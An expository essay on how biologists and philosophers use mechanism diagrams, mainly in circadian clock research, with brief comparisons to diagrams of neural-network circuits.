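# Mechanism diagrams in biology and as explanations of neural networks

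## Mechanisms, diagrams and the circadian clock

A mechanism diagram is a drawing that shows the parts of a system, what they do to one another, and how they fit together to produce some behaviour. Biologists draw these diagrams while developing hypotheses and print them in research papers, reviews and textbooks. Shapes usually stand for parts (a gene, a protein, a membrane) and arrows for what the parts do. Since the early 2000s, a number of philosophers of biology have studied these diagrams closely, because they think that explaining something in biology very often means describing its mechanism, and biologists very often do that with a drawing. More recently, researchers have begun to draw similar diagrams of what happens inside artificial neural networks.

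An accurate picture of a thing need not explain how it works. Someone who had never heard of the circulation could study an anatomist's drawing of a heart, with every chamber and valve in the right place, without learning that the heart pumps. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's *Explanation* includes a much cruder drawing, with initials for the parts and arrows for the flow of blood. It shows that the two upper chambers simultaneously push blood into the two lower ones, which then push it out of the heart. This explanation is incomplete because the drawing leaves out how the heart times its contractions, which Bechtel and Abrahamsen note involves further parts, such as the pacemaker. What must a drawing contain, and what must its reader be able to do with it, before it explains how a thing works?

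### What a mechanism is

The best-known definition of a mechanism comes from Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000). In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, they define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up condition to a finishing condition. Entities are things, such as proteins or ions, and activities are what they do, such as binding, bending, opening or repelling. They think the definition needs both because a thing causes something only by doing something, as penicillin does when it cures pneumonia.

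Machamer and colleagues give the example of how a nerve cell's voltage changes when a signal arrives. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. The cell's membrane contains channel proteins, each with a coil that carries evenly spaced positive charges. A voltage change spreading along the membrane repels those charges, so the coil turns and a pore opens. Hairpin-shaped stretches of the protein then move into the pore, and their charges make the channel selective for sodium ions, which flow into the cell and raise its voltage to roughly +50 millivolts. Each step makes the next one intelligible. Machamer and colleagues call this productive continuity, and when a mechanism is written as A → B → C, they locate the continuity in the arrows. If nobody can say what activity an arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap, even if A, B and C are well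 understood.

In 2005, Bechtel and Abrahamsen offered a rival wording, defining a mechanism as "a structure performing a function" because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. The mechanism's coordinated working is responsible for one or more phenomena. Parts and operations are close to the entities and activities of the earlier definition. Bechtel and Abrahamsen chose "operation" as a reminder that parts are always involved, typically one that acts and one that it changes, as when an enzyme operates on another molecule.

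Their other change, which matters more here, was to leave out the start and the finish. They worried that those words keep people thinking of mechanisms as linear, when a mechanism in a living body responds continuously to its surroundings. That is a fair worry about a clock, which has no finishing condition. But Machamer and colleagues explicitly allowed for forks and cycles among the stages, so probably few real mechanisms fit one definition and not the other, and the definitions differ more in what they would lead a person to look for.

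The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) compares both definitions with a third, by the philosopher Stuart Glennan, and identifies four elements common to all three: a phenomenon, parts, causal relations among the parts, and organisation. Later authors dropped "regular" from the definitions to include mechanisms that work only once or irregularly, and dropped "function" to include those that serve no purpose. The remaining definition is roughly that a mechanism consists of parts whose organised operations together produce a phenomenon.

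The phenomenon is the repeatable pattern of behaviour that someone wants to explain, and it determines what belongs to the mechanism. An organism does not come divided into separate mechanisms, and one protein may take part in several. A biologist therefore has to choose a phenomenon before asking which of the countless interacting things in a cell contribute to it and leaving the rest out of the diagram.

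### Explanation without laws

These authors were arguing against an older account, developed mainly by the philosopher Carl Hempel, that dominated much of twentieth-century philosophy of science. On that account, to explain an event is to deduce it from laws of nature together with the conditions at the time. A rainbow follows from the laws of reflection and refraction, given where the sun, the raindrops and the observer are. Machamer and colleagues replied that biology has few such laws. Ohm's law describes part of what happens in a nerve cell, but no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. Bechtel and Abrahamsen added that when biologists do have something like a law, it is usually the thing that needs explaining. Cells store energy from food in a molecule named ATP, and in the last phase of that process the ratio of oxygen consumed to ATP produced does not exceed one to three.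 Someone could call that a law and deduce the output of a particular cell from it without knowing why the figure is three. The reason, they say, is that the ATP-forming step occurs three times in the sequence of reactions that ends in water. They also searched the titles of journal articles and found 302 that contained both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis" and none that contained both "law" and "protein synthesis", though a word count proves little about explanation.

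Laws did have one clear advantage in that they generalise. The philosopher Bert Leuridan objected that biologists rarely study a single mechanism in a single cell. They study types of mechanism, he argued, and describing a type means stating a regularity, which brings back something like a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as unresolved. Levy, in *Three Kinds of New Mechanism*, shows that a mechanist can accept that mechanisms behave regularly and that generality may be a virtue in an explanation, while still denying that explaining consists in citing a regularity.

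Bechtel and Abrahamsen argue that researchers extend a finding from one organism to others by working out a mechanism in a convenient case and then checking how closely other cases resemble it. Much of what biologists know about nerve signals came from a giant axon (nerve fibre) in the squid, which was large enough to study easily. Much of the work on how cells use oxygen relied on cow hearts, because slaughterhouses had plenty of them. The degree of resemblance is a matter of judgement. Bechtel and Abrahamsen admit that this looks like a weakness compared with a universal law, but they think it is closer to what biologists do.

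On the older account, an explanation is a deduction, so its premises have to be sentences or equations, and a diagram can only be an aid for readers who have trouble following them. Perini, in *Explanation in two dimensions*, observed that philosophers had gone on working as if this were true even after most of them gave up the deductive account; some reproduced biologists' diagrams in their books and articles without analysing them as visual representations. She argued that anyone with a large enough vocabulary can translate a diagram into sentences. But the sentences would have to name the parts and then list the relations among them one by one, whereas a diagram shows both together, using marks for the parts and the positions of the marks for the relations. An explanation by mechanism needs both kinds of information. Bechtel and Abrahamsen add that people reason from such a diagram by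 imagining the parts at work and following what happens, rather than by deduction.

### The biology of a daily clock

The mechanism these philosophers have discussed most is the circadian clock, which keeps daily time in animals, and following it takes only a little biology. A gene is a stretch of DNA. To use a gene, a cell first copies it into a related molecule called messenger RNA, or mRNA. This step is called transcription. The cell then builds a protein whose sequence follows that of the mRNA, which is called translation. Some proteins inhibit the transcription of particular genes, and a protein can inhibit the gene that codes for it. Proteins and mRNA break down over time, so when a cell stops making one of them, its level falls.

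Together these facts allow a cell to oscillate. When there is little of the protein, the cell transcribes the gene freely and the protein accumulates. Once there is enough protein, it represses its own gene. Production drops, the existing protein gradually breaks down, and the gene becomes active again. Engineers and biologists call this a negative feedback loop. The oscillation lasts only if the loop has enough delay and the responses are not simply proportional to their causes.

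A circadian rhythm (from the Latin for "about" and "day") is a cycle of roughly 24 hours that an organism generates itself. It continues without outside cues, and light can reset it. Bechtel and Abrahamsen recount in *Diagrams as Vehicles for Scientific Reasoning* that the French scientist Jean-Jacques d'Ortous de Mairan put Mimosa plants in a dark cupboard in 1729 and found that they kept opening and folding their leaves every day. Biologists have since studied such rhythms in bacteria, fungi, plants and animals. In humans, sleep is the most familiar example, but body temperature also follows a circadian rhythm.

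In 1971 Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer produced three mutant strains of fruit fly. In constant conditions, one strain had no daily rhythm, one had a cycle of about 19 hours, and one had a cycle of about 28 hours. They named the altered gene *period*, or *per*; biologists write its protein as PER. The mutations changed the timing of both the flies' emergence from their pupae and their movement, which suggested that they had altered a central timekeeper and not just the machinery of one behaviour. In 1990 Paul Hardin, Jeffrey Hall and Michael Rosbash measured *per* mRNA in the heads of flies hour by hour. They found that its level rose and fell daily, peaking early in the short-cycle flies and late in the long-cycle ones. They proposed that PER directly or indirectly inhibits its own production, and they drew a diagram of this feedback loop.

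### Three kinds of diagram

Biologists who study the clock use many sorts of figure, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen sort them by the job they do:

- A phenomenon diagram makes visible the pattern that needs explaining, for instance a graph of one person's temperature over two days, or an actogram, which stacks each day's record of an animal's activity under the last.
- An explanatory relations diagram shows how a variable inside the suspected mechanism varies with another variable or with the phenomenon, as does a graph of *per* mRNA through the day in normal and mutant flies.
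- A mechanism diagram shows the parts, their operations and their organisation, such as the drawing of PER acting back on the production of PER.

Most figures in a research paper on the clock belong to the second kind. A mechanism diagram typically appears once, at the beginning to show what people already accept or at the end to show what the researchers now propose, and many papers have none. Bechtel and Abrahamsen argue that scientists use mechanism diagrams for research as well as presentation, because they also draw them while they are still comparing possible mechanisms and deciding what to measure next. Graphs alone are not enough for this, because two matching rhythms show only a correlation. Either one could be driving the other, or a third thing could be driving both.

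Bechtel and Abrahamsen worked on diagrams at the University of California, San Diego, with a group that included Daniel Burnston and Benjamin Sheredos. Their interest grew out of earlier work on discovery, including *Discovering Complexity* (1993), in which Bechtel and Robert Richardson described how scientists break a system into parts and assign each a function. Lindley Darden, at the University of Maryland, studied how biologists build and repair hypotheses about mechanisms. Carl Craver asked which parts a good explanation has to include, which led to a long dispute over what makes a model explanatory. Laura Perini came to the subject from the theory of symbols. In *Diagrams in biology* (2013), she complained that scholars were identifying diagrams by their spare look, without a theory of what kind of representation a diagram is.

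These people hold different views. Levy separates three claims that are often grouped under the name "mechanism": one about what causation is, one about what an explanation must cite, and one about method, that taking a system apart is a good way to understand it. The claim about method applies least widely. Bechtel and Richardson themselves accepted that the method may fail where the components are spread out or where their roles depend too heavily on one another.

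The San Diego group probably chose circadian rhythms partly because Bechtel also belonged to the university's Center for Chronobiology. But the clock is a good case for studying mechanism diagrams. The first diagram of the fly clock needed little more than one gene and its products, and biologists redrew it as they found more. Because the mechanism is a loop, a reader cannot simply follow it from one end to the other, and modellers had reason to turn the drawings into equations. Bechtel (2012), in *Understanding Biological Mechanisms*, uses clock research to illustrate every stage of studying a mechanism: identifying a candidate, taking it apart, putting it back together to see how its operations combine, and placing it in its environment. Circadian rhythms are also easier to study than much of biology, because they are strikingly regular and changing a single gene can shift them by hours.

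An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current language models, passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those of earlier layers, using settings that training has adjusted on large amounts of data. A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers treat as standing for one thing, such as the French language or a person's name. A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers describe as carrying out one task. To test such a description, researchers often switch off a component, run the network again on the same input and see how the output changes, much as Konopka and Benzer altered a gene and watched the flies.

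## Fixing the behaviour to be explained

A fruit fly in constant darkness keeps up a daily rhythm, and a pulse of light can shift that rhythm. A mechanism diagram that explains the shift has to include something that detects light, but a diagram that explains only why the rhythm continues in darkness does not. Similarly, mutations in the gene *per* alter both the daily rhythm and some of the fly's much shorter rhythms, so *per* could appear in two diagrams whose other parts differ. This is why philosophers identify a mechanism by the phenomenon it produces.

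Phenomena can be broad or narrow. All circadian rhythms share certain features, such as running at nearly the same speed in warm and cool conditions, and textbook diagrams explain rhythms at this level. But as Bechtel, in *Explaining Features of Fine-Grained Phenomena Using Abstract Analyses of Phenomena and Mechanisms*, points out, a research project usually aims at something much narrower, such as how far a certain amount of light delays the rhythm of one species. (Researchers who study neural networks make a similar choice when they pick a task and a set of prompts.)

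### Data and phenomena

The usual account of what a phenomenon is comes from *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward 1988), which distinguishes phenomena from data. Its simplest example is the melting point of lead, a phenomenon estimated from temperature readings, which are the data. One standard method is to put powdered lead in a very thin tube, fix a temperature sensor to the outside, and take a reading when the tube changes colour. Repeated readings differ slightly because the sensor is never at exactly the temperature of the lead and the observer never catches the exact moment when melting starts. If these small errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the average reading is a good estimate of the true melting point, about 327 degrees Celsius, though possibly no single reading equals that average.

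The readings are the data and the melting point is the phenomenon. A theory of the structure of lead can explain why lead melts at about 327 degrees, but not why one reading came out a fraction of a degree high, because that depended on the tube, the sensor, the purity of the sample and the person taking it. Bogen and Woodward conclude that scientific theories explain phenomena and data are evidence that the phenomena exist.

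They also give a way to tell a real phenomenon from an artifact of the method. A phenomenon should show up in several experimental set-ups, even though the data from each are peculiar to it. When physicists detected weak neutral currents (a kind of particle interaction) in 1973, one laboratory relied on about 100 photographs out of roughly 290,000, and another on 8 of about 330 records from electronic detectors. These very different kinds of data supported the same conclusion. If an effect appears with only one procedure, or changes a lot with the details of the procedure, researchers have reason to suspect that the procedure is producing it.

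Bogen and Woodward accept that data have causes, and that one can say, for example, that a neutral current was among the causes of a particular photograph. But they deny that a general theory can explain such results systematically, because each one would need its own long account of the equipment. Similarly, a mouse may stop running for an hour at night for many reasons, and a clock diagram isn't faulty for leaving them out.

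A harder question is how far the phenomenon depends on the person looking for it. Bogen and Woodward regard phenomena as part of the natural order and not just of how people describe it. Bechtel and Abrahamsen reply that researchers find these patterns only through cognitive work, and choose which are coherent and important enough to explain. Woodward (2011), in *Data and phenomena*, later defended the original distinction against several critics. The two views seem compatible on this point. A mouse's rhythm has a certain length whether or not anyone plots it, but somebody has to decide to look for that length and find a way to display the data that shows it.

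### Reading an actogram

The choice of display strongly affects how easily readers can see a pattern in data. In 1868 the physician Carl Wunderlich published body temperatures from more than 25,000 people, measured several times a day. The temperatures followed a daily cycle, with a low in the early morning and a peak in the afternoon, but he printed them in summary tables, where the cycle is hard to find. A line graph makes the cycle obvious, though it is still hard to judge from the graph exactly how long each cycle lasts or whether it starts at the same time every day.

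Biologists use the actogram for those questions. Here is a simplified one for an imaginary nocturnal animal. Each character stands for one hour, and a # means the animal was active.

```
Day  1  ............########....|............########....
Day  2  ............########....|............########....
Day  3  ............########....|...........########.....
Day  4  ...........########.....|..........########......
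Day  5  ..........########......|.........########.......
Day  6  .........########.......|........########........
Day  7  ........########........|..........########......
Day  8  ..........########......|.........########.......
Day  9  .........########.......|........########........
Day 10  ........########........|.......########.........
```

Time of day runs from left to right and successive days run from top to bottom. Each row covers 48 hours, and its right half appears again as the left half of the next row, which is called double plotting. If the animal stayed in darkness for another nine days or so, its active period would drift across the left edge. A plot 24 hours wide would then cut each active period in two, but double plotting would keep it whole.

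On days 1 to 3 the lights are on for the first twelve hours and off for the rest, and the animal becomes active when they go off. From day 4 it is in constant darkness and starts one hour earlier each day, so the block of activity slants to the left. The slant shows that the animal's own cycle is 23 hours, which is 24 hours minus the daily shift. If the cycle were longer than 24 hours, the block would slant to the right. On day 7 the animal gets a pulse of light just as it becomes active. The next day it starts at hour 10 instead of hour 7, a delay of three hours, and after that it again starts one hour earlier each day.

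Bechtel, Burnston and colleagues (2014), in *Representing Time in Scientific Diagrams*, go through a real actogram of this kind, which covers more than 50 days of a mouse's running. A reader can pick out four phenomena:

- The mouse is active almost only in the dark while the lights follow a normal schedule.
- Its rhythm keeps to exactly 24 hours on that schedule, which biologists call entrainment.
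- In constant darkness the rhythm continues with a period slightly under 24 hours, which they call free-running.
- A single pulse of light changes the timing of the rhythm but not its period.

The earliest actogram that Bechtel and Abrahamsen could find dates from 1926, when Johnson recorded a mouse's movements on a disk turned by a clock. He found it more informative to unroll each day's circular trace into a line and stack the lines than to compare the circles. Later researchers added double plotting, a bar for light and dark, and shading.

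An actogram with one light pulse shows the effect of light at only one hour. To show how the effect depends on the hour, biologists give pulses at many different times and plot a phase response curve, which shows the resulting shift in rhythm against the time of the pulse. Patricia DeCoursey introduced the standard form in 1960, using flying squirrels that she kept in darkness and exposed to ten-minute light pulses. Light around the time when a squirrel usually became active delayed its rhythm. Light 8 to 12 hours later advanced it, and light during the squirrel's usual day had no effect. This pattern makes sense for an animal that lives by the sun, because light early in the night suggests that dusk has moved later, and light late in the night suggests that dawn has come early.

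Hastings and Sweeney had published the same kind of information about a glowing single-celled marine organism two years before DeCoursey. Their graph contained all the information, but the pattern was hard to see because a reader had to work out, hour by hour, how far a curve departed from a set of vertical lines.

The modern curve can also be hard to read, because its time axis often doesn't show clock time. Researchers instead divide the animal's free-running cycle into 24 equal "circadian hours". For a fly with a 19-hour cycle, each lasts about 47 minutes. Bechtel and colleagues note that students can struggle to convert circadian hours into clock time.

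### Connecting the rhythm to a gene

Everything so far describes the behaviour from outside. Konopka and Benzer's 1971 graphs compared the behaviour of normal flies with that of the three mutant strains, which made them among the first explanatory relations diagrams to include a gene.

Konopka and Benzer began with the emergence of adult flies from their pupae. A fly emerges only once, so they measured this rhythm in a population by counting how many flies emerged at each time of day. In constant conditions, most normal flies emerged early in the day. The counts for the mutants showed the missing, short and long rhythms. To see a rhythm in an individual, they recorded when single flies broke a beam of infrared light, which doesn't affect a fly's eyes. The actograms gave the same result.

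Agreement between two such different behaviours is what Bogen and Woodward would want. *Circadian Clock Mutants of Drosophila melanogaster* (Konopka, 1972) adds that the mutants kept their abnormal rhythms at temperatures from 18 to 25 degrees, so the effect didn't depend on one particular temperature either.

None of this showed what the gene did. Biologists couldn't measure its products until cloning techniques arrived in the 1980s. An early study by Young, Jackson and colleagues, *A biological clock in Drosophila*, followed the gene's RNA through a 24-hour cycle of light and dark and detected no oscillation in its synthesis. But inserting normal DNA containing the gene into arrhythmic flies usually made them rhythmic. At that point someone could reasonably have drawn a diagram of the clock in which *per* was necessary but its RNA stayed constant.

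Hardin, Hall and Rosbash changed the picture in 1990 with their hourly measurements of *per* mRNA, for which they used an RNase protection assay. In this method a researcher adds a labelled strand of RNA that pairs with the mRNA of interest, then an enzyme that destroys unpaired RNA. The amount of labelled RNA that survives shows how much of the mRNA was there. (A caption in Bechtel and Abrahamsen's paper calls the resulting images Western blots, but Western blotting detects proteins.)

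With twelve hours of light and twelve of darkness, the mRNA in normal flies rose late in the day and peaked around the time the lights went off. It stayed high for five to eight hours and reached its lowest level an hour or two before the lights came on. The peak came earlier in the short-period mutant and later in the long-period mutant, as one would expect if the daily light held every strain to a 24-hour cycle, so that the speed of a fly's clock could change only when the peak came. In constant darkness, with nothing to reset the clocks, the mRNA cycled in about 24 hours in normal flies and about 20 hours in the short-period mutant, close to the 19-hour period of that strain's behaviour.

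Hardin, Hall and Rosbash (1990) did not plot mRNA against behaviour in any figure. They noted in the text how closely their results resembled the earlier ones, then proposed the feedback loop. In *Circadian Fluctuations Of Period Protein Immunoreactivity In The CNS And Visual System*, Zerr, Hall and colleagues (1990) reported other evidence that fitted the loop. They stained flies for the PER protein and found that altering the flies' genes or lighting usually changed the protein's cycle and the flies' behaviour in the same way. According to Bechtel, the protein's rhythm runs about four hours behind that of the mRNA, which is consistent with a loop but doesn't prove one.

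*Between Phenomenon and Mechanism* (Burnston 2013) helps to clarify how much these graphs had explained. It argues that philosophers had left out a stage of research between describing a phenomenon and explaining it by finding the parts and operations of a mechanism. In this stage, which Burnston calls intermediate explanatory reasoning, researchers look for precise quantitative relations among elements they already know about, such as how the rhythms of several proteins vary together in different cells or organs. These relations show which aspects of the system's organisation matter for the phenomenon, but not the operation by which one part affects another.

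Bechtel and colleagues reproduce two figures that show what he has in mind. Both concern the suprachiasmatic nucleus, the brain region that biologists regard as the central clock in mammals. The first is a colour grid with a row for each of 101 genes, ordered by when each is most active. It shows that all the genes keep cycling without light and that different groups peak at different times of day. The second places individual cells around a 24-hour clock face according to when a clock gene in each cell reaches half its maximum activity. The cells cluster together in normal mice but scatter in mice without a gene called *VIP*. So the cells need *VIP* to stay synchronised, and a biologist can know that without knowing what *VIP* does.

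It seems fair to call this explanatory, because someone who asks why the mutant's cells are out of step learns something from being told that *VIP* is missing. Bechtel and Abrahamsen don't disagree, but they say biologists typically don't count individual causal relations as the full explanation. The *VIP* figure supports both views, because it explains why the cells are out of step but raises the question of how they signal to each other.

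### How this step goes wrong

A display that brings out one pattern can hide another. Konopka and Benzer changed the length of the rows in their actograms for the two mutants with abnormal periods. The rows for the short-period fly covered 38 hours, two of its cycles, and those for the long-period fly covered 56. The blocks of activity then lined up down the page, which made it clear that each fly had a regular rhythm. But with ordinary 48-hour rows, the short-period fly's activity would have moved about five hours to the left each day. This shift was the most striking thing about the mutant, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out that the altered rows make it less apparent.

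The phase response curve can also mislead in a less obvious way. Suppose a strong light pulse sets an animal's clock to hour 6 of its cycle, whatever hour the clock had reached. A clock at hour 4 moves forward two hours, one at hour 10 moves back four, and one at hour 17 moves back eleven. A clock at hour 19 moves back thirteen, which on a 24-hour cycle is the same as moving forward eleven. The phase response curve therefore shows a delay of eleven hours at hour 17 and an advance of eleven at hour 19. The animal's response seems to reverse between those hours, even though the pulse sets the clock to hour 6 in both cases.

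A phase transition curve solves this problem by plotting the new phase against the old one. For the clock in this example, the curve is a flat line at hour 6. For a clock that light shifts only slightly, it is a wavy line that rises, on average, one hour for each hour of the old phase. Biologists call these patterns Type 0 and Type 1 resetting, after their average slopes, and Bechtel argues that the phase response curve conceals the difference between them.

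The description of the phenomenon may also need revising. Bechtel and Richardson use the term "reconstituting the phenomenon" for cases where research on a mechanism leads scientists to change their account of what it does. Further work on the behaviour can have the same effect before anyone has a well-supported mechanism, as it did with the two types of resetting. At first the types seemed to belong to different species, because Hastings and Sweeney's marine organism showed Type 0 and most studies of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* found Type 1. In 1970 the biologist Arthur Winfree found that the same species of fly showed Type 1 after short pulses of light and Type 0 after long ones. Anyone who had tried to explain the difference by looking for a part that only one species had was therefore working on the wrong question.

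## Choosing shapes, arrows and layout

A biologist who has chosen a behaviour to explain, and has some idea of the parts that produce it, still has to decide which marks to draw and where to put them. Readers draw conclusions from these choices, including some the biologist never intended. Perini set out to explain how diagrams carry meaning, which helps in understanding how readers reach these conclusions.

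### Marks and their arrangement

In any picture, at least some distances or positions mean something, whereas in a printed sentence the order of the words matters but the distance between them does not. Perini argues that diagrams use space as other pictures do, but that a reader can also break them down completely into basic marks, as a sentence breaks down into letters and punctuation. The meaning of a diagram depends on what each mark stands for and how the marks are arranged in two dimensions. A microscope photograph also uses space, but it has no such basic marks.

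Her main example is a diagram of F1 ATPase, the enzyme complex that makes ATP. It presents the binding-change model, which Paul Boyer's group developed at the University of California, Los Angeles. On this model the enzyme has three chemically identical subunits, and each cycles through three conformations (three-dimensional shapes). In the loose conformation, a subunit picks up the raw materials, ADP and phosphate. In the tight one, it grips them so strongly that they react to form ATP, which it cannot then release. In the open one, it barely holds on to anything, so the ATP leaves. All three subunits change at once, and at any moment each is in a different conformation:

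| | At first | After one change | After two changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top subunit | loose, holds ADP and phosphate | tight, holds ATP | open, empty |
| Left subunit | tight, holds ATP | open, empty | loose, holds ADP and phosphate |
| Right subunit | open, empty | loose, holds ADP and phosphate | tight, holds ATP |

The changes happen only when energy is available. So the enzyme needs energy to release the ATP, but not to form it inside a tight subunit.

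The printed diagram shows all this with very few marks. Three arced shapes stand for the three conformations, and shapes that touch belong to the same enzyme. A chemical's name in the hollow of a shape means the subunit has bound that chemical. A horizontal arrow from one cluster of shapes to the next means the enzyme changes from one combination of conformations to another. Curved arrows show what joins or leaves the enzyme at that step.

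Each position in a cluster identifies one subunit. Perini points out that the top subunit is the same one throughout and only its conformation changes, as in the rows of the table. A reader who doesn't know this could easily think the enzyme is turning, because the tight shape sits in a different position in each cluster and nothing in the marks rules out that reading. (The real enzyme does have a central shaft that turns inside the ring of subunits, but this diagram leaves it out.)

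Someone who knows the conventions can also use the same marks to draw a rival hypothesis. Three loose shapes followed by three tight ones would mean that all the subunits are loose at the same time and then all become tight. Boyer's group did not propose this, but readers can still understand the diagram, just as they can understand a false sentence.

### What the marks leave open

The arced shapes label the subunits without showing what they look like, and a letter L, T or O would work as well. In *Diagrams in biology*, Perini calls such figures compositional diagrams and distinguishes them from two other kinds.

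In a pictorial diagram, the exact course of a line carries information. Her example comes from a 1986 study of the same enzyme, which averaged many blurry electron microscope images and drew contour lines over the result, as on a map of hills. The lines crowd together where the signal drops steeply, at the enzyme's edge, so they show its outline much more clearly than the shading underneath. In a schematic drawing, only general features count, such as one thing being inside another. A textbook drawing of a cell's nucleus might use a broken line around a dark blob to show that nuclei have a membrane with pores and contain a smaller structure. The exact outline and the blob's position carry no information, which is useful because real nuclei vary.

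Perini argues that leaving something out of a figure can make an argument stronger. Boyer's group developed their model in the 1970s, when nobody knew the detailed structure of the enzyme. If they had drawn the subunits with particular shapes, they would have been making a claim without evidence.

Boyer's model implied that the whole enzyme must be asymmetric. A protein's function depends on its shape, so three subunits that always differ in what they bind must always differ in shape. In 1994 John Walker's group published a detailed structure, worked out from X-ray data, and cited it as the crucial evidence for the model. Their picture of folded protein chains looks nothing like the diagram with the arcs. To see how the structure supports the diagram, a reader has to ignore most of the structure's detail and look only for the asymmetry.

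### Whether sentences could do the same job

Perini holds that sentences can express the same content as a diagram, because a diagram breaks down into marks with definite meanings. She gives two reasons why biologists draw diagrams anyway.

One of her reasons is that people can use some information only in a diagram. The computer file behind Walker's structure lists the coordinates of the atoms. To learn the protein's shape from this list, a person would have to calculate the relative positions of a huge number of atoms, whereas anyone who knows the conventions can see the shape in a drawing. But this can't be why biologists draw the binding-change model, because a paragraph of prose explains it well enough. Her other reason, that a diagram shows parts and their relations together, applies to both drawings. She doesn't expect diagrams to help with every claim. A sentence is enough for "HIV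 infection causes AIDS" because there is no complicated arrangement to show.

This second reason is somewhat incomplete, since it describes a good fit between form and content without saying what the reader gains. Psychologists have supplied part of the answer. Bechtel, in *Diagrammatic Reasoning*, describes an experiment by Jiajie Zhang with a game in which two players take turns to pick numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Arrange the numbers like this and every winning set is a straight line:

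```
2  7  6
9  5  1
4  3  8
```

The game is therefore equivalent to noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Zhang's participants played against a computer that always moved first and never lost, so the best they could do was tie. They took much longer to work out how to tie with numbers than on a board, where they could look for lines instead of repeatedly adding. Two representations can thus hold the same information and still differ greatly in how easily people draw inferences from them, as Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon had pointed out about diagrams and sentences in 1987.

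Anta (2019), in *Indispensability and Effectiveness of Diagrams in Molecular Biology*, argues that a diagram of a molecule as complex as haemoglobin cannot be translated into sentences. A list of coordinates doesn't count, in his view, because its only use is to make a computer draw the model. A proper description, he argues, would have to state all the distances, angles and relative positions, and neither a human nor a machine could process it. He adds that biologists can read a protein's amino acid sequence off a structural model but cannot work out the structure from the sequence. When he wrote, the best methods predicted even the local folds with only about 80% accuracy.

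This seems to fail as an objection to Perini. The coordinates determine every distance and angle in the model, so a program can draw the model from them. Her argument requires only that the list contain the information, and she already accepts that people can't use it. The point about prediction is a separate one, because a protein's sequence doesn't include positions. That point also quickly became outdated. In 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the folded structures of many proteins from their sequences about as accurately as laboratory methods determine them.

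Anta is more persuasive about what readers can see at a glance. Glucose has two ring forms that differ in the position of one group of atoms, an oxygen with a hydrogen. In a common style of drawing, readers can see which side of the ring the group is on. Moving it to the other side makes a different molecule, but a small shift on the same side changes nothing. Anta suggests that a six-year-old could tell the two forms apart from the drawings but not from their chemical names. The child could presumably see that the names begin with different Greek letters, but wouldn't learn from them how the molecules differ.

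### What the layout brings out

Diagrams of the circadian clock usually contain far more than three shapes, so the choice of layout matters more. Bechtel describes a 2008 diagram of the mammalian clock by Joseph Takahashi and colleagues. In it, the proteins PER and CRY enter the cell's nucleus together and block BMAL1 and CLOCK, two proteins that would otherwise keep the genes for PER and CRY active. Wavy lines represent DNA, with dark rectangles for genes and light rectangles for promoters, the stretches where proteins bind to turn a gene up or down. Ovals represent proteins. Arrows represent operations such as transporting a protein, and lines with square ends represent inhibition.

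In this diagram, the boundary of the nucleus represents a real boundary, and a line that crosses it means that something moves in or out. Otherwise, a shape's position does not show where the thing it represents is in the cell. A newcomer might well assume that two genes drawn side by side are neighbours on a chromosome, and could not tell from the diagram that this is wrong.

Since most positions are free, whoever draws the diagram can use them for something else. In *Why do biologists use so many diagrams?*, Sheredos, Burnston and colleagues (2012) study the formats that circadian researchers have devised for developing and modifying their explanations. Two diagrams of the mammalian clock present much the same information in different formats. Zhang and Kay (2010) centred theirs on genes, as Takahashi's group had done. Each gene has its own place, and a reader can follow its protein from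 there to wherever it acts. Hiroki Ueda's group centred theirs on promoters. The clock genes share three main kinds of binding site, E-boxes, D-boxes and RREs, which drive activity chiefly in the morning, the daytime and the night respectively. Ueda's diagram shows each kind of site once, with lines connecting it to the genes that carry it and the proteins that act on it, whereas a gene-centred diagram repeats it at each of those genes.

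Zhang and Kay's diagram is more useful for following what happens to PER after a cell makes it. Ueda's connects a group of genes to one box, which makes it easier to see why they all become active at the same time of day.

Ueda's group then removed the individual genes and proteins, keeping only the three kinds of site and the ways they activate or repress one another. They analysed what remained as two motifs, or small patterns of connection. One is a delayed negative feedback loop, much like the original proposal about PER. The other is a repressilator, a ring of three elements in which each represses the next. If the first element rises, the second falls, so the third is less repressed and rises, which pushes the first back down. A patient reader could perhaps find this ring in a gene-centred diagram by tracing every line and noting which binding sites were of the same kind. The ring is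 obvious in the reduced diagram, but that diagram no longer shows which proteins do the repressing.

### Arrows

In the binding-change diagram, straight and curved arrows have different jobs. Many diagrams are less careful, and use one style of arrow for relations as different as these:

- Conversion, as when ADP and phosphate become ATP. The reaction consumes whatever is at the tail of the arrow.
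- Movement, as when PER enters the nucleus. The same protein is at both ends, in different places.
- Causation, as when CLOCK activates a gene. CLOCK is still there afterwards.
- Sequence, as when one stage follows another, whether or not the earlier one produces the later.

The difference matters as soon as anyone tries to predict something. Suppose a diagram contains A → B, and the amount of B goes up. If the arrow means conversion, A should go down. If it means that A activates the production of B, A need not change at all. And if it means only that B comes after A, removing A might make no difference to B. A reader who follows the arrows in imagination, or a modeller who turns them into equations, has to settle on one of these, and the drawing may give no help. (The lines in diagrams of neural networks raise the same question.)

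Arrows do have a strong general effect on readers. Heiser and Tversky (2006), in *Arrows in Comprehending and Producing Mechanical Diagrams*, gave Stanford psychology students a diagram of a car brake, a bicycle pump or a pulley system and asked them to describe the system in writing. The diagram had arrows for 33 students and no arrows for 34. Two coders, who did not know which version a student had seen, split each description into its smallest statements and classified each statement as describing structure (what the parts are and where) or function (what they do and what results).

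| Average number of statements per description | With arrows | Without arrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About function | 2.24 | 1.26 |
| About structure | 0.52 | 1.65 |

The students who saw arrows also used more verbs of action, such as "push", and fewer forms of "to be".

In a second experiment, students instead read a description of one of the three devices and drew a diagram of it. Of the 93 who read about how the device worked, 62 (67%) used arrows to show its operation. Only 16 of the 103 who read about its structure (16%) did so, and all 16 had high mechanical ability. So people interpret arrows as showing how something works, and also use arrows to show this in their own diagrams.

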